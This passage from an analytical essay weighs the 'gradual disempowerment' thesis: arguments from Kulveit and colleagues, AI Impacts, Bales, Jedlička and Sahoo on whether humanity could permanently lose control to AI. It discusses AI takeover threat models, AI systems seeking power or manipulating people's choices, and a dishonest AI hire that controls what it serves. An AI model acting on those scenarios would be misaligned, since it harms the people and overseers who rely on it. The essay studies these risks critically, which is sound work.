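The mechanism is plausible, but being needed is not enough to protect people. Medieval lords depended on their serfs for food, yet serfs had few rights. Being needed also doesn't always seem to be required. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote, and Norway stayed a democracy as it grew rich on oil.

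A defender of the thesis can answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work, and that pensioners have children and grandchildren whose work the state needs. These answers are reasonable, but they show that the thesis is hard to test, because no society has ever managed without human work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is hard to recognise because nobody has seen what happens without it.

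### The argument from inferiority

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts published a shorter argument for a similar conclusion, based on the quality of AI's decisions, titled *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.) The argument starts with cars. Human drivers may soon be a disadvantage and rare, and the same may happen wherever people now use their judgement.

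The argument's first premise is that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions. AI Impacts says that superior thought, lower cost or greater speed might each be enough. The difference matters because a lender may hand decisions to software that is cheaper than its staff but slightly worse at making them.

The second premise is that people will therefore give most decisions to AI, at least where competence matters. That qualification excludes many decisions. For example, countries don't choose their voters by competence, and few people would let someone else pick their spouse, even a better judge of character.

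The third premise is that AI systems will also be able to make decisions nobody gave them, because they will be good enough at manipulating situations. Anthropic's trial with 61 analysts showed that an agent can steer an expert's choices, but the researchers had told the agent which options to favour. This premise holds only if systems pursue aims of their own, or at least aims their users don't share. The rest of the argument could work without this premise.

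The fourth premise, that humans lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions, is the weakest. Control doesn't depend on the number of decisions someone makes. A bank's software may set millions of credit limits, but its executives can cut them all with one decision. AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app still chooses where to go.

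The counterargument works as long as the owner can tell whether the software is doing what she wants, just as a driver notices if she arrives in the wrong town. To show how this might fail, AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He has to hire somebody to run it. A dishonest candidate can be as impressive as an honest one, so interviews, trial periods and references won't help him much, and whoever he hires may control the company even though the child owns it.

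Most software today is closer to the navigation app, because its owner can check the results, but advice on how to design the next AI system may be closer to the child's problem.

The fifth and last premise is that a future outside human control will be bad by human standards. It might not be, since AI systems might go on doing what people would have wanted. Some philosophers also think AI systems could have interests that matter morally, so a future shaped largely by AI systems might be a good one. Kulveit and colleagues think human needs shape the present economy and state mainly through human participation, which is a reason to expect worse. Without their account or a similar one, the premise has little support.

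### Three things people could lose

Bales distinguishes three of the losses that "disempowerment" can refer to. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, including getting food and shelter and having meaningful relationships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

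Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

Bales's own argument is about AI takeover, in which AI systems seek power and get it. He mentions that a heavily automated world could also become too complex for people to shape, but sets this possibility aside. He thinks that even in a takeover, severe incapacitation and disenfranchisement mostly depend on AI systems having very ambitious goals. For example, a trading system that must make as much money as possible, forever, might seek all of the world's resources, while one that only has to advise on a single trade in the next minute has no use for them.

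In the agent-based sense of power, automated decisions alone can't amount to domination by a machine, because only an agent can dominate. A credit model that can't do otherwise doesn't dominate anyone, though the people who own it might. If an AI does count as an agent, it could dominate people without having sought power. Bales adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that the ability to control people illegitimately is already domination, so a government could create a dominator by putting such an AI in charge of its army and economy.

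Bales needs stronger assumptions to show that AI systems would actively dominate people. The systems would have to be capable enough to overpower humans but still able to benefit from human labour or be harmed by human resistance. He calls this the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to serve them better than trade. Countries often trade with each other because war harms even the winner, and AI systems might choose trade for the same reason.

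Incapacitation could happen without any system pursuing power. Suppose every lender, landlord and employer in a country uses software that rates the same group of people as bad risks. Those people can't borrow, rent or find work, although each program does only its own narrow job. Bales concedes in a footnote that many modest systems could together strip people of the resources they need. It is harder to explain how this could happen to nearly everyone, because companies that reject all their customers go bankrupt unless they have others. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that automated companies would be those other customers.

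Disenfranchisement fits the gradual thesis best. Elections could continue, with politicians choosing between options that AI systems had drafted, under laws only AI systems could interpret. This could happen without any system having an ambitious goal. Bales agrees that many narrow systems might cause disenfranchisement without aiming at it, but he thinks modelling how they would interact needs a separate paper. His doubts about takeover, which he considers speculative, therefore give no reason to accept or reject the gradual thesis.

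### Would human owners stay in charge?

Critics object that even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies, land and data centres, and could live on the profits as retirees do now. Shareholders today receive dividends even though they know little about what their companies do.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich, but argue that they could still lose influence relative to AI. They call this "relative disempowerment" and distinguish it from "absolute disempowerment", in which people can't meet basic needs. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

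The first kind could lead to the second. Suppose people own capital worth 90 and a group of automated companies is worth 10. People spend most of their income, so their capital grows by 2% a year. The companies reinvest almost everything and grow by 10%. After 50 years, people have 242 and the companies are worth 1,174. People are 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 90% to 17%. If the price of land has risen as fast as total wealth, about fourteenfold, their capital buys less than a fifth as much land as before. If food prices follow land prices, people could go hungry even though the economy has grown.

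The result depends on the assumption that the fast-growing companies don't belong to the people in the first group, but companies normally have owners. If everyone held shares in the automated companies, their share of the total wouldn't fall. If a few founders held all the shares, they would be immensely powerful and most people would not. For the wealth to belong to no human at all, courts would have to let AI systems own property, directly or through companies without human members, or the owners would have to lose control of what they legally own. This is a strong objection to the claim that humans as a group would lose their wealth, but people who own almost nothing would still have to rely on the state to share the proceeds.

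A well-designed, honest AI system could help by warning its users before things went badly wrong, but people don't always act on good warnings. For example, the Australian government's lawyers advised against the basis of Robodebt before it started.

Honest advice can add to the pressure to automate. Suppose each of the two lenders in the earlier game asks an AI adviser whether to automate. The correct answer for each is yes, although both end up worse off than if they had kept their reviewers. A better adviser would add that both lenders should ask for a regulation that makes them keep their reviewers, and the lenders might agree, since both would earn more. So AI advice could help people coordinate if they want to and somebody can enforce the result, though it is less useful to a company that is winning the race.

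### Power for machines or for a few people?

Many critics think AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few human hands than to end human control. They ask for a plausible account of how the profits could go to machines without any shareholder, politician or general managing to take them. If people were starving while AI companies built ever more data centres, a politician could win an election by promising to stop the building, and a dictator could order it stopped.

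Kulveit and colleagues mention this possibility but think AI systems could also end up with much of the power. The best argument for their view is that competition limits owners too. A company whose owner spends its money on human comforts grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything, as its AI system advises. If the slower company fails, only owners who follow the advice remain, and they may have little real choice. This argument is close to Critch's story of the production web and has the same weakness, which is that a monopolist or a dictator faces much less competitive pressure and can act on their own preferences.

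Rentier states also support the critics' case. Oil made some governments less dependent on their citizens, and the power went to ruling families and generals. This is good evidence that people can lose influence when a state stops needing their work, but it gives little reason to think the influence goes to whatever replaces them. Unlike oil, AI can also give advice and carry out orders, so rulers might eventually depend on it in ways they never depended on oil. But a small group could take power long before then.

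In Bales's terms, humanity isn't disenfranchised while a single human dictator still shapes civilisation. This distinction matters little to everyone else, since the dictator would dominate them. But it does affect the choice of remedy, because rules on who may own and command AI systems would help much more against a dictator than against a process that no owner can control.

### How much control do people have now?

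It is hard to say what people would lose, since nobody fully controls society today. If most citizens of a democracy wanted to shut down a particular data centre, they couldn't simply do so, because courts protect the owner's rights. Powerful companies sometimes ignored the law long before modern AI. Critics therefore suspect that "gradual disempowerment" is just another name for a long-standing inequality.

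A majority that gets its way slowly is in a different position from one that can't get it at all. Enough determined voters can elect legislators who change the law on data centres, and courts and police will usually enforce the new law. Humanity would have lost something important if those officials could no longer make a data centre comply. Unequal power among people is also a serious problem, but it doesn't show that people as a group have already lost control.

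Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change by tracking the share of national income that AI receives, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the complexity of laws, and how much of what people read or watch comes from AI. These measures would all be useful, but none tracks control directly, because AI systems could make most corporate decisions under rules that people wrote and can change. Finding out whether people still have effective control would require looking at what happens when they try to use it, for example whether a law that companies dislike still changes what their AI systems do.

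### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out the ways people resist. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse, and none that slows the process down, and that they show people as onlookers while society moves towards disaster.

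Jedlička thinks history makes a permanent loss of control unlikely, because workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He imagines two political camps forming, one of people whose living depends on AI companies and one of people who have lost work or independence. Their conflict could delay, redirect or suddenly reverse automation.

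Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government keeps tight control over both AI and public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. He thinks the biggest disruption could even come before very advanced AI arrives, because people would react to the expectation of it. He calls this a "social singularity".

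The criticism is fair about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, protest and revolution, but think AI would weaken them. Police with good enough AI could predict a protest and prevent it. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters won their rules while studios still needed writers, and the same strike might achieve nothing in 2040 if studios no longer need them.

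Resistance is therefore most effective early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also accepts that early choices can lock societies into a path. A rule that people win now might last for decades, and so might a dependence they fail to prevent.

His argument shows that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, and that a forecast that only extends present trends deserves little confidence. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI might even lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

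### From reversible parts to an irreversible whole

The thesis is that people could lose influence permanently, not just for a time. Sienicki and Sienicki set a high standard for this. Humanity would have to lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose every realistic way of getting it back. Dependence on AI isn't enough, and neither is failing to recover by some date, because people might still recover later.

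The legal right to take decisions back could survive all of this. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the authority and physical access to stop a system, but finds it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. The Post Office has been in roughly this position with Horizon, and its way out is to hire other companies. If every organisation were in this position at once, there might be no other companies to hire.

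Suppose a country has 100 lenders that all use software to decide on loans. Each would need 50 trained reviewers to return to human decisions, and the country has only 300 reviewers left. Any one lender could switch back tomorrow by hiring 50 of them, and so could any six together. But all 100 would need 5,000 reviewers, so they can't all switch back at once. Someone who checked the lenders one at a time would find each delegation reversible and might wrongly conclude that the whole arrangement was too.

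The arrangement still isn't permanent. If each reviewer can train two more every year, the country would have 900 reviewers after one year, 2,700 after two and 8,100 after three. It could return to human review in less than three years if someone paid for the training and the lenders could keep operating in the meantime. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped people from rebuilding their skills.

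*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests one way small delegations might add up to a permanent loss of control. In this scenario, governments keep moving money and experts from long-term work to whatever crisis is most visible. Each time, they rely more on AI and lose some of the people who could have questioned it. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs so much more than using the existing AI systems that no government will pay for it. People still vote and officials still approve budgets, but neither group can judge the AI's recommendations.

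In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures follow from the equations and the numbers chosen for them, so they aren't evidence about how long real governments have. The mechanism is more useful because it explains how a loss that people could repair today might become harder to repair every year.

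Whether it does become harder makes an enormous difference over long periods. Suppose people who have lost control have a 20% chance of regaining it in any decade. The chance that they still haven't done so after a century is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and after two centuries it is about 1%. Now suppose the chance halves every decade, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on. The probability that they never regain control is then

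0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

The first decade is the same in both cases. So for a loss of control to be permanent, the chance of recovery must be low and also keep falling quickly. This is why Jedlička's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues about feedback is so important. Even a deep loss of control will probably end some day if protests, crises and new generations keep giving people fresh opportunities, but it may not if each lost decade leaves them with fewer skills and less leverage.

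For many reversible delegations to become one irreversible loss, several things would have to be true together:

- Organisations would have to depend on each other's automation so much that few could go back alone. This is already true of high-frequency traders, but not of care homes.
- The skills, records and equipment needed to go back would have to disappear faster than people could replace them, and keep doing so for decades. Individual organisations have let this happen, but usually they could turn to others for help.
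- Voters, legislators and owners would have to be unable or unwilling to use the rights they still had, even after failures bad enough for everyone to notice. Public anger ended the English exam algorithm in four days, so this condition would need AI systems, or the people who command them, to have become much better at preventing or ignoring such anger.
- No country could keep a working alternative for others to copy. One country with human-run banks, courts and ministries could train people from everywhere else.

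Competition between countries could threaten that last safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country may fall behind others if it gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence. It would have to decide how much wealth, or strength relative to its neighbours, it would give up to keep its people in charge.
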